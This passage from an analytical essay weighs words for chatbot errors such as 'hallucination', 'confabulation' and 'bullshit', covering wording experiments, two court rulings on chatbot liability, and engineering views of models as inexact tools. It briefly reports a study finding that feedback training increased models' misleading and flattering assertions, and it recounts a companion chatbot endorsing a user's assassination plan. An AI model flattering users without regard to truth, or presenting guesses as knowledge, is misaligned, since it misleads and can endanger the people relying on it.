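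However, a company can blame its machine without using a psychological word. Firms told customers about "computer errors" long before there were chatbots, and "the model made an error" could serve the same purpose. Hicks, Humphries and Slater propose calling chatbots "bullshit machines", but a bullshitter is also a kind of speaker. In *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject "hallucinate", "bullshit" and "confabulate", arguing that the human mind is the wrong model for a chatbot's mistakes.

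### The defence of a technical term

People who keep using the word can answer much of this by pointing out that technical terms drift from their original meanings. We say that a computer has a virus or a memory without thinking that it is ill or recalls its past. The Cambridge Dictionary already includes the AI sense of "hallucinate". OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements", so a text model can hallucinate under that definition without perceiving anything.

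This defence depends on the term having a reasonably settled technical sense, which it did not have in 2023. *AI Hallucinations* collects definitions from that year that differ in what they count. One, from health research, covers a model's responses "not derived from its training data". By that standard, a correct answer found through a web search would be a hallucination, while a popular myth copied from the training text would not. Another definition covers "subtle mistakes", and a third covers untrue statements made with high confidence. Two research groups could therefore publish hallucination rates for the same chatbot while counting different things. This is a practical reason to define the term in every study that uses it, whatever one thinks of the metaphor.

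LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) attack the defence more directly in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*. A word is polysemous if it has several related meanings, as most common words do, and this is usually harmless. It becomes strategic, in their terms, when speakers benefit from one meaning but can retreat to another. They call this practice "glosslighting". For example, a company might announce that its new model hallucinates less, and the public might picture a mind that has become saner. If a philosopher objects that the model has no mind, the company can reply that it only meant a kind of statistical error.

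One of the critics' examples is a headline about a claim by Anthropic's chief executive that AI models hallucinate less than humans. It shows how hard it can be to tell which meaning of the word is intended. The comparison makes sense under OpenAI's definition, because people often make plausible but false statements. But nobody would normally call a colleague's wrong date a hallucination, so a reader who takes the word in its everyday sense will misunderstand what the executive was comparing.

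LaCroix and colleagues call the practice strategic if its effects are foreseeable and institutions reward it, even when the speaker is sincere. This charge is easier to make than one of deliberate deceit, but it depends on what audiences infer from the word. Their paper is a philosophical analysis, and headlines are weak evidence of what readers believe.

### Experiments on wording

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct test of whether wording affects blame. The researchers recruited US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had each read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles about either language models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. Each text had a human-like version and a plain version with the same content. In the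 human-like version of one article, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do"; in the plain version, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

After the researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, 718 participants remained in these four groups. Another 97 read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI, to check that a single reading session could change opinions. All 815 answered questions before and after reading. In one set of questions, they ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility for some harm. One case involved an everyday error of the kind people call a hallucination, in which a restaurant chatbot gave the wrong opening hours and a customer arrived to find the place closed.

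Hou and colleagues reported their results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means the data are five times as probable if the wording makes no difference as if it does. By convention, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including all three rankings of responsibility. The evidence was inconclusive on the remaining outcome, whether AI will come to match human teachers.

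The results for language models alone were more mixed. The evidence favoured no effect on seven of the 13 outcomes, including the developer's responsibility. It was inconclusive on how much participants blamed the user and the AI system, and weakly favoured an effect on the question about teachers. Hou and colleagues also asked participants to describe a picture of a conversation with a chatbot, to test whether reading human-like language led them to use more of it. For language models, they found strong evidence of no difference, with a Bayes factor of about 18.

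After a single session, people who read the articles on catastrophic risk saw AI's effect on society as less positive, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change, and had less confidence in safety testing. But the evidence favoured little or no change in how much they blamed users or developers, with Bayes factors of 4.8 and 3.3. Views about blame may be slow to change, which limits what the experiment can show about responsibility. If a frightening text does not change them, a few altered verbs are unlikely to. Hou and colleagues say that repeated exposure over a long period might have effects that a single session, which took 38 minutes on average, would miss.

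Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested whether describing a product in human-like terms affects trust. They invented eight pairs of similar products, such as two health apps or two shopping assistants, and wrote a human-like description and a plain one for each product, both under 80 words. Each of the 954 participants saw a human-like description of one product next to a plain description of the other. Participants chose which product they would trust more, which they expected to give better output, or answered both questions. Overall, they were no more likely to choose the product with the human-like description.

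There was an exception in the first of their two studies, which had 333 participants. The researchers divided human-like language into four categories, one of which was words that present the machine as thinking, perceiving or experiencing. "Hallucinate" would fall into this category. When participants said which product they would trust for themselves, they chose the one described in these terms 363 times out of 642, or about 57%, compared with about half if the wording had no effect. The difference is statistically significant, but it rests on only four products, and the researchers concluded that the combination of product type and language type mattered more than human-like language in general. The descriptions also advertised what the products could do, and a word for a failure might well have the opposite effect on trust.

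Bender and Inie both co-authored this experiment, but its results fit poorly with their 2026 article, which states that human-like language "promotes misplaced trust, over-reliance, and dehumanization". However, a choice between two imaginary products is a poor measure of over-reliance, since nobody in the study had to act on an answer. Their article also cites research in which people associated the term "artificial intelligence" with more competence than terms such as "decision support systems".

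How a company presents its product may matter more than the verbs it uses. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) reports, as its title indicates, that people attribute different mental capacities to language models described as companions. But calling a model a companion gives it a role in someone's life, which tells the reader far more than the single word "hallucination" does.

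None of these experiments tests the word "hallucination" itself. Hou and colleagues changed many expressions at once, and Inie and colleagues described products without mentioning their errors. A simple, direct test would be to show people the same wrong answer from a chatbot, call it a "hallucination" for some and an "error" for others, and ask who was responsible. Researchers could also give participants a second answer and record how many check it. Until someone does this, the claim that the word misleads the public is plausible but untested, and the nearest evidence suggests that any immediate effect is small.

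### Who answers for an error in court?

Critics could reply that blame matters most when someone has suffered a loss and a company has a reason to avoid paying. Two court cases show what happened when people tried to hold a company responsible.

Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral when he consulted the chatbot on Air Canada's website. It told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But Air Canada did not allow applications after the journey, and it refused him a partial refund. According to Business Law Today, the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that the chatbot had also linked to the page with the correct policy. Moffatt took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

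Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a legal mailing list, quotes the relevant paragraph of the tribunal's February 2024 decision. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The tribunal described this as "in effect" a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website. Many accounts of this famous argument say that Air Canada itself claimed the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

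The tribunal decided the case on the basis of negligent misrepresentation, which means careless false information that causes a loss to someone who was entitled to rely on it. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, gave him untrue or misleading information, and was negligent, and that he relied on the information and lost money as a result. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man because its chatbot provided inaccurate information* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from older law, which already held people liable for their pre-programmed automated tools.

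Air Canada tried unsuccessfully to distance itself from its chatbot, as the critics feared companies would. Its argument relied on the idea of a representative and did not need the word "hallucination". That idea is closer to the job titles companies give their chatbots, such as "assistant" and "agent", than to any name for their errors.

The second case began in 2023, when the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT produced a summary in which the foundation accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit and had never held the post that the summary gave him. He sued OpenAI, the company that made ChatGPT, for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI.

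The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact. ChatGPT had displayed a message that it could not open the link to the lawsuit, and OpenAI warned users that the output could be wrong. Riehl soon established that the summary was false, and he did not publish it. The judge also found that Walters had not shown negligence by OpenAI or "actual malice", which in American law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is true. Walters had argued, in essence, that it was careless to release a system known to produce made-up statements about people. The judge did not accept that the system's capacity for error was enough to prove fault, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and warn users. Finally, she found that Walters had suffered no loss for which he could recover damages.

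The judge in this case examined OpenAI's own conduct and found that Walters had not proved it was at fault. Nobody held the machine responsible in the company's place. No one was liable for the false accusation of embezzlement because OpenAI had given warnings and taken care, and Walters had not been harmed. Two rulings cannot show how the word affects voters or legislators, which is what worries the lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center. They do suggest that a judge deciding who should pay will not be swayed by what the error is called.

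Plainer language may not make companies more accountable, though some critics hope it will. In Walters's case, warnings that the chatbot could produce incorrect information helped the company, because a reader who knows that the output may be wrong has less reason to treat it as fact. Such warnings are already plain. They don't mention a mind, and they mean much the same as Fayyad's "we understand that these models make errors". Air Canada's link to the correct policy did not protect it in the same way. Moffatt had asked the airline about its own fares, believed the answer and paid for a ticket.

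## Do "confabulation", "bullshit" or "fabrication" describe the errors better?

People who reject "hallucination" disagree about what should replace it. Some prefer "confabulation", which comes from medicine, and others prefer "bullshit", which has a technical meaning in philosophy. Still others prefer "fabrication" or plain descriptions such as "inaccurate". Most of these words suggest why a chatbot gives a wrong birthday, so we can compare them with what researchers have found about the causes.

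### Confabulation

A person confabulates when they fill a gap in memory with a false account without meaning to deceive anyone. For example, a patient with amnesia who has spent the week in hospital may say, and believe, that she was at work yesterday. Healthy people do it too. Pantsar and Fabry mention young children, hypnotised adults and participants in experiments on decision-making.

The journalist Benj Edwards argued for the word "confabulation" in the online magazine Ars Technica in 2023. He accepted that ChatGPT does not work like a brain, but saw a similar "gap-filling principle" in the way it covers missing information with plausible words. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also uses the term. He considers confabulation a normal feature of human memory and thinks language models do much the same thing.

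The US National Institute of Standards and Technology chose "confabulation" for its 2024 list of generative AI risks, defining it as confidently stated false content. The institute noted a complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to machines, but "confabulation" does so too.

In *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to the medical journal NEJM AI, Vannacci (2026) argues that "hallucination" wrongly implies an error of perception and that "confabulation" is the better borrowed term. He also distinguishes ordinary from delusional confabulation and says that the distinction has practical implications for clinical settings. Human confabulation ranges in severity from a healthy person's invented reason for a choice to Anton's syndrome, in which blind patients insist that they can see.

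If chatbots confabulate, they should make errors most often where they have little information, and supplying the missing information should help. Both are true of their errors about birthdays. Confabulation describes Claude's error even better when it wrongly attributed a paper to Andrej Karpathy, whose name was only half familiar to it.

Other errors don't fit. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in a word that was in the prompt. A model that repeats a popular myth has learned the wrong thing, so it has no gap to fill. A model that adds a clause to its summary of a contract may have the whole contract available.

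Confabulating patients also tend to believe their stories and may stick to them when someone argues, whereas ChatGPT often produces an apology as soon as the user points out a mistake. This difference exists whether or not a language model can believe anything.

The biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu raise a different objection in an essay that the website Globeistan reposted. They argue that both "hallucination" and "confabulation" imply a malfunction, whereas a chatbot that gives Mars a population of 2.5 billion is working as designed. The objection to either word is more convincing for a base model than for an assistant that normally declines questions it cannot answer.

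Pantsar and Fabry object that specialists have never agreed on what confabulation is. Some define it by memory, others by language or by the speaker's poor evidence. Edwards avoids this difficulty by choosing memory. But in the philosophy of memory, someone confabulates when they seem to remember an event from their own past and the apparent memory has no real connection to any such event. A chatbot has no personal past to misremember. Edwards could reply that he meant only filling gaps in knowledge, as a person might do with a colleague's birthday without seeming to recall any event. But "confabulation" would then mean little more than "guessing".

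### Bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave "bullshit" its technical meaning in *On Bullshit*, a 1986 essay that became a book in 2005. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes the central passage, which compares the bullshitter with the liar. Both pretend to be trying to tell the truth. The liar has to keep track of the truth because he wants to lead people away from it. The bullshitter hides that he doesn't care whether what he says is true. A student who talks confidently in a seminar about a book he hasn't opened is bullshitting, even if some of his remarks are correct.

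In June 2024 Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued that ChatGPT fits this description. They first divided Frankfurt's idea in two, because some of his own examples don't involve deception. An advertiser who suggests that smokers are as brave as cowboys doesn't care whether that is true, but hardly expects anyone to think he believes it. Hicks and his co-authors call speech "hard bullshit" if the speaker is indifferent to its truth and intends to mislead people about his aims, and "soft bullshit" if he is indifferent but doesn't intend to mislead them in this way.

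They then argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, whether or not the program has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to tell the truth. If it has intentions, they must come from its design, and its designers built it to produce text that resembles human writing. Much human writing is true, so the program will be right more often than chance, but only as a by-product. They acknowledge that a rock is also indifferent to truth, and nobody calls a rock a bullshitter. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces sentences that look like someone's assertions.

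Hicks and his co-authors are more cautious about hard bullshit, which requires an intention. One way to find an intention in ChatGPT is to look at its function. If its function is to pass for an ordinary partner in conversation, then it misleads people about the kind of thing they are dealing with. Another way is to adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. They think we will predict ChatGPT better if we treat it as wanting to sound human than as wanting to be accurate.

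Their conclusion covers correct answers as well as wrong ones, since indifference to truth does not depend on whether a sentence happens to be true. This is a useful warning, because finding one answer correct does not show that the next one will be. It also makes "bullshit" a poor name for errors. If everything a chatbot produces is bullshit, the word does not distinguish a wrong birthday from a right one, and we would still need another word for the errors.

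#### Is a model indifferent to truth?

In *Output first*, a talk on the philosophy of chatbot bullshit, Wyatt summarises a reply by David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan (2025). They agree that language models sometimes produce bullshit. But they point out that a model tuned for correctness appears to track the truth, so it is misleading to call the model wholly indifferent to it.

Evidence on how models work counts against the term "bullshit", which implies complete indifference to truth. Nguyen and colleagues found that a model's preference for answering over abstaining was usually stronger when a question had an answer than when it did not. In Facebook's own tests, its Blender chatbot made far fewer errors once it could search the web, whereas Hicks and his co-authors doubted that connecting a chatbot to a database would help much, because they thought it would use the material only to make its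 text more convincing.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater could reply that a bullshitter may often be right, and that tracking the truth is not the same as caring about it. If caring requires feelings or a conscience, they would be correct, but then no measurement of a chatbot could count against their claim that chatbots bullshit. If caring only requires that the output depend on what is true, their claim can be tested, and the result will differ between models.

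Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, comes closer to the second view. She argues that language models can bullshit but need not if they have appropriate guardrails. In her account, a model's tendency to bullshit depends on how it is made, much as the tendency varies between human speakers. The kind of safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA could reduce that tendency.

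The same researchers' comparison with exams suggests why "bullshit" still sounds apt. A student who guesses in an exam wants the right answer, so he isn't indifferent to the truth. But if a wrong answer loses no marks, he has no reason to admit that he is guessing. A model trained to do well on such tests will likewise present guesses and knowledge in the same tone. The model resembles Frankfurt's bullshitter in what this tone conceals, but not in being indifferent to the truth.

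#### Does indifference require someone to be indifferent?

Other critics say the term cannot apply to a program at all. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a blog post, argues that a program can no more be indifferent to truth than a mathematical function can be indifferent to its output. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, from November 2025, adds that Frankfurt's project was moral, since we blame a bullshitter for not caring about the truth when he could have.

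Pantsar and Fabry apply this to both kinds of bullshit. Even the soft kind, as Hicks and his co-authors define it, involves a speaker with an "agenda", and ChatGPT has none. For the hard kind, Hicks and his co-authors move from ChatGPT having an intention to other people ascribing one to it, but a user who treats ChatGPT as if it wanted to deceive does not give it that wish. Hicks and his co-authors also shift at times to what the developers intended. Pantsar and Fabry see no evidence that OpenAI set out to deceive people about what ChatGPT does, and say that OpenAI's intentions would not explain ChatGPT's mistakes.

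Hicks and his co-authors have a fallback, which is that the people who use the program are the bullshitters. A student who submits a ChatGPT essay without caring whether it is true is bullshitting in Frankfurt's full sense. Mark Liberman, who wrote the Language Log post, reached a similar view and called the output of such programs "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy". This account fits the careless student well, but not someone who sincerely asks when Adam Kalai was born and gets the wrong date, because nobody in that exchange is bullshitting.

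#### Measuring it

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sidesteps the question of whether a model can care about anything by measuring how far its claims depend on what it treats as likely. The researchers estimate a model's "belief" in a statement from the probability it gives that statement in a multiple-choice question. They then record whether the model asserts the statement to a user. Their Bullshit Index is

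*BI* = 1 − |*r*|

where *r* is the correlation between belief and assertion over many cases, and the vertical bars mean that its sign is ignored. If the model asserts exactly the statements it gives a high probability, *r* is 1 and the index is 0. If its assertions have nothing to do with those probabilities, *r* is 0 and the index is 1. A model that always asserted the opposite would have an *r* of −1 and an index of 0 again. This matches Frankfurt's distinction, because a consistent liar has to keep track of the truth.

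The researchers also built a test with 2,400 scenarios for 100 AI assistants. They found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide the training, made bullshit significantly worse. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering increased some forms of it, especially empty rhetoric and "paltering", which means misleading someone with statements that are true.

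These results give "bullshit" a definite use in describing a model that tells people what they would like to hear. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) describes an extreme case. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told his chatbot companion that he was a trained assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot assured him that he was "well trained" and that the plan was viable. That reply seems much more like flattery without regard to truth than like filling a gap in memory.

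But the index does not measure error. If a model gives a popular myth a high probability and repeats it, that statement adds nothing to the mismatch, even though it misinforms the user.

#### Judging the output

Gunkel and Coghlan would rather identify bullshit by flaws in the text, such as falsity, exaggeration or shallowness, than by the speaker's state of mind. Wyatt develops this idea, starting from an example based on the work of the philosopher Florian Cova. A waiter in Nice describes a dish as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence", and the customer gets sardines in oil. The name is connected to the dish, and an experienced diner could work out what it means, but it is still bullshit. For Cova, a statement is bullshit if it looks like an interesting contribution to an inquiry but a minimally competent person who looked closely would find it much less interesting.

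Wyatt's own definition is simpler: a statement offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. By this standard, a list of five articles that do not exist is bullshit, but a chatbot's report that finds real flaws in a draft is not. He defines bullshitting as carrying out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. If we assume every wrong answer on SimpleQA is useless to the person asking, then o4-mini, which got most of the questions wrong, was bullshitting on that test, but gpt-5-thinking-mini was not.

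This version avoids the problem of intentions and does not count correct, useful answers as bullshit. But it no longer implies anything about why a statement is bad, which is what made Frankfurt's term informative. It also does not match the category of errors, because a vague or irrelevant answer can be bullshit without being false, and a slightly wrong figure may be accurate enough for the inquirer's purpose and so not be bullshit.

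### Fabrication, mirage and plain description

"Fabrication" is a natural word for an invented reference or court case, and unlike "hallucination" and "confabulation", it does not name a symptom. But it implies more intent than "hallucination" does, because people usually fabricate things on purpose. Someone who says that an accountant fabricated a receipt is accusing her of fraud. The word also sounds wrong for a miscount of the letters in a word, or for a myth that the model copied from its training text.

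"Mirage" avoids suggesting that the machine has a mind. A mirage is an image formed by light bending in the air, and a camera can photograph it, so the traveller makes the mistake by taking it for water. A commenter on the Language Log post made a similar point about bullshit, saying that people deceive themselves about what a chatbot is doing. This describes misplaced trust quite well, but it does not describe the wrong date, which is wrong even if the reader doesn't trust the chatbot.

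Pantsar and Fabry ask what is wrong with descriptions such as "undesired", "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong". These words are not interchangeable, as their own classification of chatbot mistakes shows. It separates failures of language, such as an incoherent sentence, from false statements and from offensive or discriminatory output. "Undesired" covers all of these, as does Bender and Inie's "undesirable output". "Factually incorrect" covers only the false statements, and it also misses errors such as a summary that adds a true fact that isn't in the original.

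Pantsar and Fabry have doubts even about "error". In software engineering, the word usually means a flaw in how people developed a program, and a "bug" is a case where the program does not run as its programmers intended. A language model can give a false birthday without either. They suggest that "issue", a broader term for problems in developing or using software, may be more accurate. But "issue" could also refer to a slow server or a confusing menu. In everyday English, an error is something incorrect, so a user can call a wrong date an error without knowing anything about software faults.

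### Does any word for the mind fit?

Pantsar and Fabry think it is a mistake to search for a better mental metaphor. They rely on George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory, from the 1980 book *Metaphors We Live By*, that metaphors are part of how people think as well as how they speak. A metaphor maps parts of something familiar onto something less familiar. When someone says "I'm a little rusty today", for instance, they use what we know about machines to describe a mind.

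According to Pantsar and Fabry, there are at least three ways for a metaphor to fail:

- The two things may be too dissimilar. "Snakes are just big worms" leaves out the fact that a snake can kill you.
- There may be no workable way to match the parts of one to the parts of the other. They give "mathematics is poetry" as an example.
- The familiar thing may itself be unclear. "Life is hell" explains little, because religions describe hell in very different ways and most people know more about life.

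They find that "hallucination" fails in all three ways. They make the familiar point that chatbots do not perceive anything, and argue that producing a sentence is a kind of action, so its parts do not match those of a perception. Specialists also agree only on a basic definition of hallucinations. "Confabulation" and "bullshit" fail mainly because chatbots lack the memories, aims and concerns that the words presuppose.

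They consider the reply that this is only a way of talking, and answer that some people will take the metaphor literally. Almost nobody thinks a thermostat has desires, but people are more tempted to think a chatbot does because it converses fluently, and those who think so may turn to it for sensitive emotional advice. They also consider the reply that journalists and companies use these words in an everyday sense, so philosophers should not hold them to clinical definitions. They respond that everyday concepts are no clearer, citing research in which people understood even common words such as "pain" and "lying" differently.

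Their test seems too strict. A mind differs from a machine at least as much as from a chatbot, but calling a person's skill "rusty" still works because the speaker means only that the skill has suffered from lack of use. Biologists argue about whether viruses are alive, yet millions of people have learned from the term "computer virus" that some programs copy themselves and spread. A metaphor should be judged by whether the particular inference people draw from it is true of the new case. "Hallucination" does badly by that standard too if it leads people to assume that the rest of a chatbot's output is sound, but that has little to do with whether specialists agree on a definition.

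Pantsar and Fabry also treat the failure of these metaphors as evidence against describing chatbot mistakes in terms of the human mind at all. Three examples are little evidence for such a general claim, and the exam comparison is a good counterexample. It compares a model to a student deciding whether to guess. The two situations match closely, and the comparison led to a proposal about scoring that researchers could test. The student is human, like the patient and the bullshitter, but the comparison claims only that the student and the model face the same incentive.

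In the abstract of the 2024 version of their paper, Pantsar and Fabry named hallucinating, confabulating and bullshitting as the most popular metaphors. They dropped confabulating from the abstract when the paper appeared in the philosophy journal Synthese in 2026, but their general conclusion was the same.

### The defence of metaphor

Gunkel and Coghlan don't object to metaphors as such, and Osler reports that they consider "hallucinate" and "confabulate" more apt than "bullshit" in Frankfurt's sense. They also argue that comparing a language model to a human bullshitter describes the model in human terms, which is the fault that supporters of "bullshit" find in "hallucination". A human bullshitter doesn't care about the truth but is capable of caring, and it is highly contentious whether a language model is.

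This is consistent with their view that chatbots do sometimes produce bullshit if "bullshit" describes a bad piece of text, as in "that reference is bullshit", rather than the attitude of whatever produced it. A person can call a horoscope bullshit without having an opinion about the astrologer's sincerity.

Osler agrees with them that the best test of a metaphor is how well it helps people understand the threats these systems pose to knowledge and society. She is inclined to think that several metaphors can be useful, because each brings out something different. The evidence on causes partly supports this: "confabulation" suits a guess about a half-familiar name and "bullshit" suits the flattery that Chail received, but neither suits the miscounted Ds.

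To choose between several words, however, someone has to know what caused the error. A user who gets a wrong birthday cannot see whether the model filled a gap, copied a mistake or misread a web page. The user can still use a general word for the output, such as "error", and researchers who have identified the cause can then name it.

| Word | Implied cause | What it gets right | What it gets wrong |
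|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | A gap in memory | Models often guess where information is thin | Miscounts and copied myths involve no such gap; a chatbot has no personal past |
| Bullshit (Frankfurt's sense) | Indifference to truth | Guesses and knowledge come in the same tone; some models flatter users | Training rewards accuracy; the word covers true answers too |
| Fabrication | Invention | Chatbots do produce references to works that don't exist | Suggests intent; does not fit miscounts |
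| Mirage | The reader's misinterpretation | Fluent text invites misplaced trust | The statement is false however anyone reads it |
| Undesirable output | None | Assumes nothing about a mind | Includes insults and dangerous advice |
| Factually incorrect | None | Says what is wrong with the statement | Misses true additions to a source |

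## What does it mean to treat a language model as an inexact tool?

People who use an inexact tool expect some of its results to be wrong and plan for it. A cook with an unreliable oven, for example, checks the cake before the timer goes off. To treat a language model this way, someone has to decide which tasks can tolerate its errors and how much effort to put into finding them. Fayyad leaves most of that work to the user, while Shaw gives much of it to software engineers.

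### Errors like those of a forecast

Fayyad compares a chatbot's errors with those of economic and financial forecasts. People who rely on these forecasts expect some error and allow for it in advance. For example, a shop that forecasts sales of 1,000 umbrellas may order 1,100. Speaking to Northeastern University, Fayyad calls ChatGPT and similar models "glorified auto-complete" that produces likely text much as a phone's keyboard does. He says the models cannot tell a correct sequence from an error, so the user has to notice and fix mistakes. Researchers have tried using other language models to check the output, but he points out that these make errors too.

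A language model predicts text, so comparing it to an inexact forecasting tool accurately describes where its output comes from. The comparison is less helpful for deciding what to do about errors. A sales forecast can be off by 5% or 50%, and a business can cover the smaller error by holding extra stock. When a model gives the wrong title for a dissertation, the error has no size, so the user can't allow a margin for it.

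The shop also learns at the end of the season how far off its forecast was. Denning (2025), in *Forecasting*, writes that people who seriously intend to use a model for prediction validate it by running it many times and calculating the error between its output and that of the real phenomenon. This assumes that they can define and measure the error. The shop gets the true sales figure by waiting, but someone has to look up the true title to check the one a language model gave.

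Tests such as SimpleQA measure how often a chatbot is wrong on a particular kind of question, using questions whose answers the testers already have. The results don't show a user which of today's answers is wrong. Weather forecasters have the same difficulty and deal with it by stating a probability, such as a 30% chance of rain, but a chatbot usually gives an answer without one.

Fayyad also says that a tiny change to a prompt can produce a very different result. An error rate measured with one wording may therefore not hold for another. Such sensitivity is hard to reconcile with his hope, in the same article, that people will come to trust AI systems not to behave erratically.

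### Good enough for the purpose

Shaw's argument starts from ordinary software. In the strict sense, a program is correct if it does everything in its specification, a precise description of what it is supposed to do. Shaw retells a case, described forty years ago by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, in which meeting the specification was not enough. A computer controlled a chemical reactor, partly by opening and closing a valve that let in a catalyst. If a fault occurred, the program had to "leave all controlled variables as they were". The plant's engineers meant that the temperature and pressure should stay the same, but the programmers thought "controlled variables" meant values in the software, such as the setting of the valve. When a fault occurred just after the computer had opened the valve, the program left it open and the reactor overheated.

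The program met its specification as the programmers understood it, but it was not fit for its purpose. Shaw thinks fitness for purpose, which means being good enough for a particular use, is usually a better aim than proven correctness. She uses the economist Herbert Simon's word "satisfice" to mean working until a solution is good enough and then stopping. Most software developers already do this, because handling an occasional failure, or even ignoring it, often costs less than preventing it.

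Shaw asked in 2021 whether software engineers should rethink correctness, and returned to the question in a 2024 essay with her colleague Eunsuk Kang. In her 2026 keynote, she says that generative AI makes the question harder to avoid because its results are only "probably approximately correct". The phrase comes from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who defined it precisely for programs that learn a rule from examples. The rule is "approximately" correct if it is wrong on no more than a chosen share of new cases. The word "probably" allows for a small chance that the examples were unrepresentative and led to a worse rule.

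For example, suppose a program has a million possible rules to choose from, one of which is always right, and picks any rule that fits all its examples. We want a 95% chance that the chosen rule is wrong on at most 10% of new cases. The number of examples that is certain to be enough is

(ln 1,000,000 + ln 20) / 0.10 ≈ 168.1

or 169 examples in practice. The 20 is one divided by the 5% chance of failure that we accept. The guarantee holds only if the new cases come from the same source as the examples, which is often untrue of chatbot users' questions. Shaw uses the phrase more loosely than Valiant. She means that a language model's results are sophisticated predictions, so any assurance about them has to take the form of a probability.

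#### Consequences and oversight

How good is good enough depends on the use. Shaw (2021), in *Myths and Mythconceptions*, included a chart that she used again in her keynote. It places applications by how serious a failure would be and by how likely a person is to notice a problem in time to do something about it. The corners of such a chart might contain these uses of AI:

| | A person will probably notice | A person will probably not notice in time |
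|---|---|---|
| **Mild consequences** | Suggesting titles for a talk | Labelling holiday photographs automatically |
| **Serious consequences** | Summarising a contract for a lawyer who then reads it | Driving a car on public roads |

A speaker can ignore a suggested title they dislike, so almost any error rate is tolerable. If software labels a photograph of Lisbon as Porto, people may never notice the mistake, but little depends on it. Shaw's own example of the most serious case is driverless cars, where software acts among the public with no one ready to step in. She thinks rigorous proof of correctness is worth the great effort it takes in such cases.

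The contract summary is harder to judge, because its safety depends entirely on the lawyer. A false summary wastes a few minutes of her time if she reads the whole contract carefully, but if she reads only the clauses the summary mentions, she may never find the one it left out.

The idea behind the chart is older than chatbots. In her lecture slides, *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*, Shaw discusses it under the heading "scaling cost to consequence" and traces it to a paper she published in 2000. InfoQ (2015) reports her related warning that as automation increases, people have fewer opportunities to oversee it and careful engineering becomes more necessary.

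A product can also move across the chart without anyone deciding to move it, which Shaw calls "creeping automation". A law firm might start by using a chatbot's summaries to decide which contracts to read first. A year later, busy staff might be approving contracts based on the summaries alone. Even if the model and its error rate were the same, the firm would now need much stronger evidence that the summaries were right.

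### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Engineers often build dependable things from materials that vary. Shaw's slides use the history of bridges as an example. Roman builders learned from collapses and repairs, without calculating the size or shape of a bridge. By about 1750 engineers had tables of the properties of their materials, and by about 1850 they could formally analyse a bridge's structure. Today they also add a safety factor, making a beam strong enough for several times the load they expect, in case the steel is weaker than it should be.

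With information, one equivalent of a safety factor is repetition. Suppose three programs each answer a yes-or-no question, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two programs are wrong or if all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, and with five programs it would be about 0.9%. But if the programs always made the same errors, the majority would still be wrong 10% of the time. An article from Bocconi University says that language models from different organisations have similar biases because their developers all train them on as much of the internet as they can. It concludes that if one model is wrong, another probably is too. The models are unlikely to share every error, so asking a second one may still help, but less than it would if their errors were independent.

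A check that works differently from the language model is more likely to catch the model's errors. If a summary of a contract quotes a clause, search software can look for those words in the contract. A calculator can redo a sum. These checks don't make the model more reliable, but each prevents one kind of error from reaching the user.

Putting unreliable parts in a sequence has the opposite effect. If a task has ten steps and the system gets each right 95% of the time, independently, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. This matters for agents, which are language models that use software tools to act over many steps. *Beyond Code* (2026), from the Computing Research Association in the United States, lists problems for teams of agents, including separately produced outputs that fail to work together. An engineer would therefore want checks between the steps as well as at the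 end.

#### Credentials

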